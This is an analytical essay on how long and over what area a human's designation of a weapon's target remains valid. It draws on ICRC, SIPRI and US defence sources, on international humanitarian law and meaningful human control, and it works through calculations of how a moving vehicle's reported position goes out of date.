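# How Long, How Far and How Wide a Human Target Designation Holds: Limits in Time and Space for Weapons

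## What an operator fixes by designating a target

Target designation is a person's choice of what a weapon will strike. Soldiers designate targets when they shine a laser on a tank, enter a bridge's coordinates into a bomb, or send a drone to search a stretch of sea for warships. A rifle bullet hits a moment after the shooter chooses the target, but missiles, drones and mines can strike anywhere from seconds to months after the choice. In that time the target may drive off, other vehicles may drive in, or the reason for the attack may disappear.

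Limits in time and space are a response to this gap. A weapon can carry a timer after which it no longer strikes, or a stored boundary that it must not cross. Whether such a limit is tight enough depends on how long, and over how large an area, the operator's choice still determines what the weapon hits. That depends on whether the operator designated an object for a sensor to follow, a position on a map, or an area with a description of what the weapon may strike there.

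### An object that a sensor follows

When an operator designates a particular object, a sensor keeps observing it, and the observations attributed to that object form a track. The operator has chosen which object the weapon strikes, but the weapon determines when and where, because it follows the object. The choice holds for as long as the observations in the track really come from that one object.

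The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Under this definition, given in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026), "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous. The US Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in its directive on autonomy in weapons (DoD, 2023), which calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

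Some of these weapons are launched before their sensors have detected the target. A crew fires a "lock-on-after-launch" missile towards the place where it believes the target to be, and the missile's own sensor, the seeker, switches on later in the flight. The missile then homes on what the seeker finds in its "acquisition basket", the space it can view at that moment. DoD still classes these missiles as semi-autonomous, on the understanding that crews use tactics and procedures to maximise the probability that the basket holds only the selected targets. The crew has chosen a particular object, but the missile carries only a place to start looking and a kind of signal to look for, so it may home on a different object in the basket that gives off the same signal.

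A speaker in the ChinaTalk newsletter piece *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who believes that a certain radar is a legitimate target and fires a missile at it. Some distance on, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile in between, and the radar could be on top of a school. Crews generally cannot recall a homing munition once they have fired it, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), and the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre compares such weapons to an attack dog that police send after a suspect.

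### A position on a map

A satellite-guided bomb steers to coordinates the operator enters, so it need not detect a target. US forces have used GPS-guided missiles and bombs since Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq (CNAS, 2021).

The operator chooses a point on the ground, and the bomb only has to reach it. The operator believes that a particular object is at that point, but the bomb cannot check. For a bridge, that belief is about as reliable as the map. For a vehicle, its reliability depends on the location error (the distance between where observers believe the vehicle is and where it actually is) and on whether the vehicle stays put. If the vehicle leaves, the bomb hits empty ground or whatever has taken its place.

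An operator who designates a target knows before launch where the strike should fall and can find out what else is there. This assumes that the guidance works. An enemy can divert a bomb from its target point by transmitting false satellite signals, and the ICRC argues that nobody can assess whether using a precision-guided munition is lawful when an enemy uses such countermeasures without understanding how the munition's guidance works.

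### An area together with a target profile

An operator who knows that enemy warships are somewhere in a strait, but not where, can designate the strait and describe the ships in a target profile. The profile is the sensor pattern (shape, heat, radar signal, speed) that the weapon treats as a target. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the UN talks on the subject, describes it as "a generalized approximation of a type of target". On the ICRC's account, the user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike.

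The operator still chooses the search area, the period in which the weapon is active, and the target profile. Within those limits, the weapon determines which object it strikes, when and where, and how often if it can strike more than once. Several existing weapons work this way, and they differ mainly in how wide the limits are. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) lists missiles and torpedoes that crews fire into a target area, where on-board sensors then select the object. It places loitering munitions, which circle and search over a wide area for a long time, and encapsulated torpedoes, which wait motionless under water, among the weapons with greater freedom.

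The form a designation takes can depend on what the operator knows as well as on the hardware. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons for attacking air-defence missile sites, the HARM homing missile and the Harpy loitering munition. A person directs the HARM at a target, which it has only a short flight to find, whereas the Harpy searches by itself. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, makes the same point with a US Navy missile meant for Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The Navy had no good way of telling the missile where the ships were. According to the article, the weapon would have been a homing missile instead of a wide-area search weapon if the Navy had been able to do so.

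Sometimes the person and the weapon each make part of the choice. CNAS describes munitions in which a person selects a concentrated group of targets, a carrier releases guided submunitions above it, and each submunition picks its own target within the group. DoD accepts a group as the object of a person's choice only if it is discrete, so a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a particular model of tank does not. In effect, the operator must have selected things that are actually there, rather than a kind of thing that might be.

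### How the choice and the strike come apart

A designation can become outdated even when the target stays in place. Troops who were in a hotel last night may have left by this morning, and a bridge matters less once the enemy column has crossed it.

A target's movement affects each form of designation differently. Designating a position stops working once the target has moved beyond the reach of the weapon's effects. Designating a tracked object works until the track breaks. If the operator designates an area and a profile, the vehicle they had in mind may drive out of the area while the weapon keeps searching for anything that matches the profile.

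A weapon that has to recognise its target may also strike other objects that fit the description, and the risk depends on the target profile. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, but a weapon designed to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers has a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

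These causes usually act together, as a scenario in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now hunt single tanks in the area that supposedly belonged to the formation? The article holds that this would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the drones stay within the area where the brigade sent them to search, and it asks the Pentagon to clarify its definition. (In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not last.)

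Whether the operator's choice still covers the tanks after they scatter depends on how the drones find them again. If a sensor has followed each tank since the first sighting, the choice carries over, because the tanks are demonstrably the same ones. If the drones look for anything in the area shaped like a tank, they are applying a description of a type, which DoD's definition of a group excludes. Both methods would lead the drones to strike the same vehicles if no other tanks were within reach, but relying on this requires knowing what else is in the area.

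### A different object, or the right object too late

A weapon can go wrong in two ways after a person designates its target. It can strike a different object, as when the drones find a tractor or a tank from another unit. It can also strike the chosen object after the reasons for attacking it no longer apply.

A lapse in the reasons for choosing a target is easier to overlook, because the weapon has done what it was built to do. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), addressed to the states negotiating on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Better tracking would only bring the weapon to the bus more reliably. A short interval between choice and impact would help, as would a person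 who looks again and can still call the weapon off.

The distinction also affects how to read test results and incident figures. DoD defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on the wrong vehicle counts, but the strike on the bus might not, because the operator did intend to hit that bus. Incident figures based on this definition might therefore leave it out. Range trials can show how often a weapon confuses one vehicle with another, but not how often it hits a vehicle that has stopped being a target, because no vehicle on the range stops being a target during the trial.

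The reasons for designating a target lapse faster for some targets than for others. Tanks, warships and military radars are what lawyers call military objectives by nature, and their status changes little from hour to hour. A requisitioned car is a military objective only while the army uses it. A person's status can change within seconds if they surrender or are wounded. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to military objectives by nature. This restriction would reduce the risk of a lapse but not remove it, because a tank that is still a lawful target may be beside a queue of civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

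### The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances in which it takes place. The relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC sets them out as follows.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
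- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also do what is feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once they learn that its target is no lawful one, or that the harm would be excessive.

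The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is hard to fulfil with a weapon that nobody can recall. The ICRC concludes that users of autonomous weapons must satisfy themselves before activation that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and active period, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. This follows from its view that the attack begins at activation, though it acknowledges that opinions on that point diverge. It adds that changes become more likely, and larger, as the area and duration grow.

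In the ICRC's view, a built-in limit such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty of precaution, and the rules may require the attacker to use another available weapon that would let a person intervene before impact.

### The running example

The calculations in later sections use one invented case. Observers report a military vehicle and locate it to within 20 m. It can drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h). In one version, the vehicle is in a town with 10 similar vehicles per square kilometre. In the other, it is in a desert with 0.01 per square kilometre, or one in every 100 square kilometres. "Similar" means that the weapon's sensor could not tell them from the target. Nobody has checked what these vehicles are, and a cautious reviewer would assume they are civilian.

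The circle covers about 0.00126 square kilometres. If the similar vehicles are scattered at random, the expected number of them inside it is the density times the area:

- town: 10 × 0.00126 ≈ 0.013, or about one chance in 80 that another similar vehicle is in the circle;
- desert: 0.01 × 0.00126 ≈ 0.000013, or about one chance in 80,000.

At the moment of the report, the position therefore identifies the vehicle well in both places. The figure for the town is probably too low for a target in traffic, because real vehicles bunch together on roads and in car parks. If similar vehicles are scattered at random, as assumed above, the nearest one is on average about 160 m away in the town and 5 km away in the desert.

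The report soon goes out of date, though, because the vehicle covers 20 m in 1.3 seconds at full speed. This movement matters immediately if the operator designated the vehicle by position, but only once the track breaks if a sensor is following it. If the operator designated an area and a profile, the density of similar vehicles matters from the start, because every one in the area is a candidate.

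All these figures concern the risk of striking an object other than the one designated. If the vehicle is a requisitioned truck and the soldiers hand it back to its owner after the designation, a weapon in the desert, with no other vehicle for kilometres, would almost certainly hit the designated truck, but the strike would be just as wrong as in the town.

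## Why the choice needs limits in time and space

An operator may correctly designate a requisitioned truck as a target, and an hour later soldiers may hand it back to its owner. The situation can change this way without either the operator or the soldiers doing anything wrong. The argument for limits in time and space starts from cases like this and has four steps.

1. A person must judge an attack before launching it, and can only judge effects that they can foresee.
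2. To foresee the effects, the person must know the surroundings in which the weapon will strike as well as the weapon itself.
3. This knowledge goes out of date as time passes and gets thinner as the area grows.
4. A person who is to control what the weapon strikes must therefore limit both the time and the area.

### The steps one by one

Judging whether an attack is proportionate means forecasting both the civilian harm and the military advantage, and a person has to make that forecast. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons regulation, argued this at an expert meeting whose proceedings are published as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). In his view, a machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles runs a process but does not apply the law, and a commander has to work out beforehand what that process will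 lead to.

Knowing how a weapon works is not enough to know what it will hit. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability has a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome. An anti-vehicle mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense because it explodes when something heavy enough drives over it, but the soldier who lays it cannot know whose vehicle that will be. Range trials improve knowledge of the process, but the outcome also depends on who uses the road.

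Moyes argued that a longer operation reduces control because people and objects enter or leave the area in ways the commander could not anticipate, and because the commander's own intentions may change after the launch. To show why area matters, he described a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of a group. Such an attack may be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about the ground they are on, and at some point a legal judgement about the attack stops being reasonable. Moyes did not say where that point lies.

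The problems of time and area also make each other worse. In the example town, an observer might check all ten similar vehicles in one square kilometre. A search area five kilometres on each side would hold about 250 of them, and the first ones would have driven off long before the observer reached the last.

The fourth step is weaker than the others, because knowledge goes out of date only if nobody renews it. Participants at the 2016 ICRC meeting heard about C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. Its computer constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which it may fire. A system like this could run for a long time on fresh information. A speaker said that C-RAM operated for limited periods and that there had been no reports of collateral damage in 11 years, but this is a record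 of shooting at shells, so it is weak evidence about weapons that hunt for vehicles. The argument therefore shows that a person in control needs a limit on how long the weapon may act on old information and on how much ground it may cover that nobody has looked at, but not that every weapon needs a short total running time.

### Meaningful human control

Most of the scholarship on this argument uses the term "meaningful human control". According to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the organisation Article 36 coined the term and developed the idea in briefing papers for delegates to the CCW meeting of November 2013. Article 36 deliberately left the word "meaningful" open because it wanted states to discuss how much control is enough, and it presented the phrase as a way to structure that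 discussion.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposes three components of such control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon's design and their training allow them to control it effectively. Time and area matter to the second component because information about the context goes out of date first.

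Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, reasoned that humans must have some control over a machine's use of force, and that this control must involve understanding. Their premises were that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

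At the ICRC meeting, Moyes argued that human control should apply to the individual attack, because the legal duties of planners and commanders attach to attacks. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs boundaries in time, space and purpose. If commanders judged only a whole campaign, they could find it acceptable overall even though it contained strikes that would each be unlawful. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the concept of an attack in this direction, so that a weapon that searches for targets across a province for a week could count as one attack, with one legal judgement at the start. He concluded that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

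In its position paper of October 2025, the ICRC counts attacks differently, treating each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, although all of these attacks begin at activation. An attacker may consider several strikes together when assessing the military advantage only if they belong together, for example if they all serve to destroy one air-defence system. Even then, the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. The two ways of counting lead to similar demands. Moyes wants a person to judge again before each new attack, while the ICRC wants the person to have judged every possible strike beforehand, which is hardly possible when a weapon operates for a week across a province.

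The ICRC's central demand is a "context-specific" human assessment, in which people decide whether a particular object is a lawful target in the circumstances and remain accountable for that decision. Users of autonomous weapons have to decide this before they know which object will trigger a strike. According to the ICRC, they can do so only if strict constraints on the weapon and its environment keep the number of possible outcomes small. On this view, nobody has made the required judgement if those limits are missing, which is a stronger claim than that limits make attacks safer.

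In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give an account of control that does not start from the law of war. It has two conditions. Under "tracking" (which is unrelated to sensor tracks), the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", people must be able to follow an outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition includes a time limit. A weapon that stopped as soon as the reason for the attack lapsed would satisfy the tracking condition however long it flew. Existing weapons mostly cannot do this, since a missile's seeker cannot detect that a bridge lost its importance when the enemy column crossed it. A timer is a crude substitute that stops the weapon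 at about the time people expect the reasons to have lapsed.

### Three kinds of control

In June 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC brought experts together to work out what control means in practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) reports the results and sorts the available measures into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on its environment, and controls through human–machine interaction.

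Timeouts, geofences and narrow target profiles are parameters of use. Controls on the environment include exclusion zones, fences and warnings, which keep civilians out while the weapon is active. Human–machine interaction covers supervision and the ability to intervene. A timeout ends the operation before the operator's knowledge is too old, a fence keeps that knowledge accurate for longer, and a supervisor updates it.

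One measure can partly make up for another. If jamming cuts the link to the supervisor, the operator needs tighter parameters. If the ground is too large to fence, more depends on supervision. The experts tried combinations on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found none that suited them all. Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless expect most situations to need all three kinds of control, but think supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow cases, where the weapon attacks only objects and the other controls make the user certain enough that civilians are not at risk.

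The paper treats mobility and duration as factors that generally increase unpredictability. It gives no figures for either, so a reviewer can use it to decide what to ask about but will have to find the values elsewhere.

### Cancelling an attack after launch

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or specially protected, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC also considers this duty customary law, which would bind states that have not joined the Protocol.

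Something can become apparent only to a person who is watching, and that person then needs a way to act. The ICRC paper of 2019 lists three requirements for supervising an autonomous system: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so. If a drone sends back live pictures but has no abort command, the operator can see the wrong vehicle drive into view but cannot stop the attack. An abort command is little help if the drone sends nothing back, because the operator cannot tell when to use it.

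An attacker who launches a weapon that nobody can recall cannot cancel the attack afterwards. The law requires only feasible precautions, but in the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon cannot justify leaving out a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. The duty to take precautions can therefore affect the choice of weapon. If the attacker has no munition that a person can still divert after launch, all the checking has to happen beforehand.

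How long the duty to cancel an attack lasts depends on when the attack begins, which lawyers dispute. Some hold that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The user could then cancel only between detection and firing, which may be too short a time for any person to act. Boulanin and colleagues hold, like the ICRC, that it begins at activation, because from then on anyone or anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. They draw on a 1982 survey in which military lawyers generally felt that an attack occurs when a mine directly endangers a person. On this reading, if a weapon searches for six hours, its user has a duty to cancel for six hours. A user who cannot recall the weapon has no way to fulfil that duty during that time.

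Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, and few people think this makes artillery unlawful. A shell is in the air for about a minute and lands near a point the crew chose. Little can change in that time, and the crew knows where to look for changes before firing. A munition that searches for hours differs from a shell in degree, because it takes longer and covers a larger area.

Limits are needed even when a person supervises the weapon, because people are poor supervisors of automatic systems. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. Boulanin and colleagues attribute these to operators who could not regain a grasp of the situation in time. The commander responsible for the Patriots described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Attention also declines over a long watch, so a long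 duration weakens supervision as well as the original information.

It is also hard for a few people to supervise many drones. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose work Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed that running a group of robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. A swarm of 20 drones with one warhead each would therefore need 41 people. The formula dates from 2010, and better interfaces may have reduced the number since, but a brigade that launches a swarm with one operator is relying almost entirely on the limits it set beforehand.

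Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that militaries may need to design and use such systems at human speed. If they do not, a weapon without a recall function should at least stop by itself. The ICRC wants such weapons to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism with a backup. A timer that triggers this mechanism ends the attack as a person cancelling it would, but at a fixed time, whether or not anything has changed. It would stop the weapon too late to protect the truck that soldiers return after five minutes.

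### An empty sea and a busy street

Duration and area alone are poor measures of danger. A torpedo that waits for a week in waters no merchant ship uses may threaten nobody except the enemy. A weapon that protects a tank by firing metal pellets at incoming rockets works within seconds, but can still kill someone walking past. Such cases may make limiting time seem pointless.

Moyes anticipated part of this at the ICRC meeting. He accepted that a commander might understand a large area at sea better than a small one on land, but claimed that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time mean less control. A reviewer can therefore say that two hours over a town allow less control than one hour over the same town, but cannot compare the town with the sea. The claim also counts against setting a single numerical limit for all weapons and places.

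Requiring that no civilians be present cannot replace the limits, because civilians may arrive later. A strait that is empty at noon may have a ferry in it at four. A crew that has launched a torpedo knows only that the water was empty when somebody last looked, and perhaps what the shipping schedules say. A longer limit is acceptable where the area is empty, but how much longer depends on what could enter and how fast.

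Limits in time and space are necessary for control over a weapon that selects its own targets, but some places, such as a street, change too fast for any useful time limit to be short enough. A ten-second limit does not protect a person next to a targeted tank, and a geofence does not protect a person inside it. According to the ICRC, militaries already use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them. The ICRC treats mines as the major exception. It adds that current interest in mobile, offensive systems with broader types of target could weaken these practices.

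### Control earlier in the targeting process

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that the debate concentrates too much on the person who launches the weapon, because control is distributed over the whole targeting process. Commanders set objectives, analysts identify targets, lawyers review them, and planners choose the munition and the time. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, yet we would not normally say the strike was out of human control. If Ekelhof is right, a short interval between the pilot's decision and the impact is weak evidence that people controlled what the bomb hit.

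This is a good description of how air forces work. Boulanin and colleagues agree that control is spread over many people, and they want safeguards throughout the chain. But they deny that earlier involvement can replace control at the point of use, because people involved earlier cannot judge circumstances that do not exist yet. For example, an analyst who approved a type of truck as a target last month knew nothing about the particular truck on the road today.

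Which side is right seems to depend on the target. For the bridge, the planners could settle almost everything in advance, including where it is, what it is made of and what stands next to it, but not whether it still matters or who is on it. For a moving vehicle, and even more for an area with a target profile, the most important facts arise after the planners have finished. Ekelhof's description also gives a reason to start measuring time before launch. If analysts, lawyers and planners all work on a target first, the information may be hours old when the weapon leaves the aircraft, and an engagement timeout that starts at launch does not count those hours.

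### Better sensors and existing law

Some authors think that limits in time and space are needed only until the technology improves. In their view, a weapon with good enough sensors could check the facts again just before it strikes, and would need less control from its user. Others hold that IHL requires people to make judgements, however sophisticated the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues found both views at their workshop, and report that the two groups agree in practice on the three kinds of control, at least for now.

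The technological argument has become stronger since then. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a 2012 blog post about a photograph whose joke no program could explain, and current image models can explain jokes of this kind. A munition may still fail to interpret a scene with smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to deceive it. A weapon that reliably detected a bus next to its target and turned away would let some designations hold for longer. It would help much less with facts that aren't visible, such as whether the men in the truck are still soldiers or whether the commander still needs the truck destroyed.

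Governments have also objected that new rules are unnecessary because existing law already forbids what the critics fear. The United Kingdom took this position in 2016, according to Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016), which criticizes the government for giving no substantive reasons. Article 36 is a party to this dispute, and there is a decent reason for the position. If the acceptable time and area depend so much on the circumstances, a commander who applies the general duties case by case may get a better result than a fixed rule would. Boulanin and colleagues themselves warn that setting detailed technical criteria for control may be counterproductive.

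Moyes replied that the general duties do not settle the decisive questions of how much a commander must know about the area and how far a group of vehicles may spread before it stops being one military objective. He also saw a problem with relying on national weapon reviews. Reviewers test a weapon against the concept of an attack, so the test becomes easier to pass if the weapon itself leads states to widen that concept.

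The ICRC takes a position between the two. It derives most of its proposed limits from existing law, and says that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of them. It wants a treaty because states disagree about what existing law implies, and because that law leaves some questions open. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should write the limits down and how precisely. A government that considers existing law sufficient still has to explain how its commanders can foresee the effects of a weapon that searches without limits on time or area, and it is hard to see how they could.

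### A test for a particular limit

Boulanin and colleagues say it is fundamental to the lawfulness of an attack that the user's assumptions about the target and its environment remain valid. This suggests a practical test in which the reviewer lists the facts that must stay true between the designation and the strike, and asks how long the operator can rely on each.

The table does this for a requisitioned truck in the town and a tank in the desert, both moving and with no sensor tracking them. The durations are rough judgements about an invented case.

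| What must stay true | Truck in the town | Tank in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon will strike the vehicle that the observers saw | Seconds | Minutes |
| The vehicle is a military objective | Only while soldiers use it, which may end at any time | Days or longer |
| No civilians are within reach of the weapon's effects | Seconds | Perhaps hours, if someone has checked the surroundings |
| Destroying the vehicle still serves the operation | Hours, until the plan changes | Hours, until the plan changes |

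The shortest entry in each column sets the limit for that target. The time runs from the last observation of the fact, so if a report was ten minutes old at launch and the weapon flies for five, the fact must hold for fifteen. For the tank, the limit is in the first row, and a few minutes may be enough for a strike. For the truck, no realistic flight time is short enough. The attacker would need an observer who knows who is driving the truck, watches it until impact and can still divert the weapon. A sensor track would lengthen only the first of the four entries in each column.

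If the operator has designated an area and a target profile, the facts in the table must hold for every object in the area that could trigger a strike, so the least stable object sets the limit. An operator who does not know what those objects are cannot fill in the table. Activating the weapon anyway would, in the ICRC's view, be an indiscriminate attack, and a shorter timeout alone would not change that.

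## How long a designation holds for a moving target

If a vehicle moves and no sensor follows it, the observers' report of its position becomes more out of date every second. Simple arithmetic gives the time after which the report no longer identifies a single vehicle. This calculation covers only the first fact that must hold until impact, which is that the weapon will strike the vehicle the observers saw.

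### Where the time goes

The delay starts when a sensor observes the vehicle and ends when the weapon strikes. During that time, people or computers have to turn the observation into a position, send it on, decide on the strike and prepare the weapon, and then the weapon has to travel to the target.

*Sensor to Shooter Timeline Equation* (Cannon, 2004), a briefing from the US Army's office for tactical missiles, gives a nominal delay of 280 s for a missile fired at a vehicle on a road about 40 km away. After an observer measures the vehicle's position with a laser rangefinder and calls in the mission, the command step takes 20 s, the launcher 20 s and the flight 240 s. The briefing has no separate entry for the observer's work or the call.

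Sending data from a distant sensor can take longer than the weapon's flight. *Alternatives for Military Space Radar*, a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of proposed radar satellites, estimates that if the satellites scanned a wide area in fine detail, sending the data to the ground could add two to seven minutes, even over a fast relay the Air Force was then planning. Over an existing relay it could add 40 to 180 minutes. Turning the data into a usable report would take further time. If the radar watched only a 10 km by 10 km square, the transmission delay would be negligible.

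Cannon notes that computers can take over many command steps, but that checks on the rules of engagement, harm to civilians and friendly fire are more likely to need a person, and that each human step adds delay. In the briefing's example, though, the whole command step takes 20 s out of 280 s. A vehicle at 15 m/s could drive 4.2 km in the full time and 3.9 km if the command step took no time. Removing the person would therefore do little to keep the information fresh when the flight is long. The case for removing the person is stronger for a weapon that flies for ten seconds, because the decision then makes up most of the delay.

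Long flights cause the same problem at sea. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the anti-ship version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile flew at three quarters of the speed of sound. At that speed it would take about half an hour to fly 300 miles, and in that time a ship at 30 knots can sail nearly 30 km.

### The worst case

The simplest model assumes that nobody knows which way the vehicle went and that it may have driven at full speed in a straight line:

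possible distance from the reported position = initial error + speed × delay

The vehicle must be somewhere in a circle with this radius. The expected number of other similar vehicles in the circle is its area, π times the radius squared, times their density. In the running example, with an initial error of 20 m and a speed of 15 m/s, the radius after a delay of 60 s is 20 + 15 × 60 = 920 m.

| Delay | Possible distance | Area (km²) | Other similar vehicles, town | Other similar vehicles, desert |
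|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 0.0013 | 0.013 | 0.00001 |
| 10 s | 170 m | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 60 s | 920 m | 2.7 | 27 | 0.03 |
| 280 s | 4,220 m | 56 | 560 | 0.56 |

The distance grows steadily with time and the area grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the time from 60 s to 120 s almost quadruples the number of other vehicles in the town, from 27 to 104.

If a weapon searches the whole circle, cannot tell the vehicles apart and is equally likely to strike any of them, its chance of striking the right one is (1 − e^−N) / N, where N is the expected number of other vehicles. After 60 s that chance is about 4% in the town, where N is 27, and 99% in the desert. With one other vehicle expected, it is 63%.

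The worst case may overstate the error, because observers often know a vehicle's speed and direction, and a weapon can aim ahead of it. For a weapon that does so, Cannon calculates the error as the square root of the sum of three squares: the error in the first position (10 m), the error in the estimated speed multiplied by the delay (1.2 m/s × 280 s = 336 m), and the error with which the missile reaches its aim point (10 m). The total is 336 m, against 14 m for a parked vehicle, so nearly all of it comes from the delay. The worst-case model gives 4,220 m for the same delay.

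The smaller figure depends on what the driver does. The 1.2 m/s is a sensor's error in measuring the vehicle's speed at one moment, and it does not account for what the driver will do in the next five minutes. Cannon acknowledges that the error increases if the speed changes before impact. The 336 m is also a typical error, not an outer limit. If it is a circular error probable, the measure the briefing uses for the missile's own accuracy, half of all vehicles would be farther away than that.

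In the town, both models rule out the strike, because a circle of 336 m would hold about 3.6 other similar vehicles and the worst-case circle about 560. In the desert the figures are 0.004 and 0.56, so a reviewer could accept the strike under one model and reject it under the other. The choice of model then depends on whether the vehicle is on a road without junctions or on open ground, and whether its driver has a reason to turn.

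Roads also limit where a vehicle can go. On a regular grid of streets, the places within reach form a diamond with about 64% of the circle's area, which would reduce the count in the town from 27 vehicles to 17. This reduction is unreliable because the other vehicles are concentrated on the same streets.

### From an acceptable number to a time limit

A reviewer can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the number of other vehicles that seems acceptable. Suppose that this is 0.1, which means roughly one chance in ten that any other similar vehicle is in the circle. The largest acceptable radius is the square root of 0.1 / (π × density), which is 56 m in the town and 1,784 m in the desert. Subtracting the initial error of 20 m and dividing by 15 m/s gives the time limit:

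- town: (56 − 20) / 15 ≈ 2.4 s;
- desert: (1,784 − 20) / 15 ≈ 118 s.

No single time limit suits both the desert and the town. If the desert's limit of 118 s applied in the town, the circle there would contain about 100 other similar vehicles. If the town's limit of 2.4 s applied in the desert, hardly any weapon could strike a moving vehicle there, even with nothing else for kilometres that it could mistake for the target. A compromise of 60 s would be about half the desert's limit and 25 times the town's.

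The town's limit is so short partly because the initial error uses up 20 of the 56 m before the vehicle has moved. Where there are more than about 80 similar vehicles per square kilometre, as in a traffic jam, the limit is zero, because the reported position doesn't single out one vehicle even when the observer reports it.

The other inputs matter less than the density. If the vehicle can drive only half as fast, the town's limit rises to about 5 s. If the reviewer accepts one other vehicle in the circle instead of 0.1, a tenfold increase, the limits rise to 11 s and 375 s, but the town's limit is still far below the 280 s in Cannon's example.

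The figure of 0.1 is illustrative, and IHL contains no such number. A rule could set the acceptable number and leave commanders to work out how many seconds a designation holds in each place. The weak point would be the density. Commanders would need to know how many vehicles the weapon's sensor could confuse with the target at that place and hour, and peacetime traffic counts may be badly wrong in a war. If nobody can give a figure, a cautious reviewer would assume a density like the town's.

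### The National Research Council's analysis of 2000

A more detailed public analysis of the same problem is in an appendix to the National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000), a study of how the US Navy could connect its sensors and weapons. The analysis examines how often, how accurately and how promptly a surveillance system must report a target's position for a weapon to hit it. An earlier study for the Navy had already found that a weapon needs a steady stream of reports, not just one.

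The committee assumed that an observer stays on station and sends repeated reports, and that the surveillance system can recognise the target and attribute all the reports to one track. A computer estimates the target's speed and heading from them. The target keeps to a general course but deliberately manoeuvres at the times that make the tracking error largest. "False contacts", real objects that a sensor can confuse with the target, are scattered around it at random. The committee also assumed the worst case, in which the weapon or aircraft arrives just before the next report is due.

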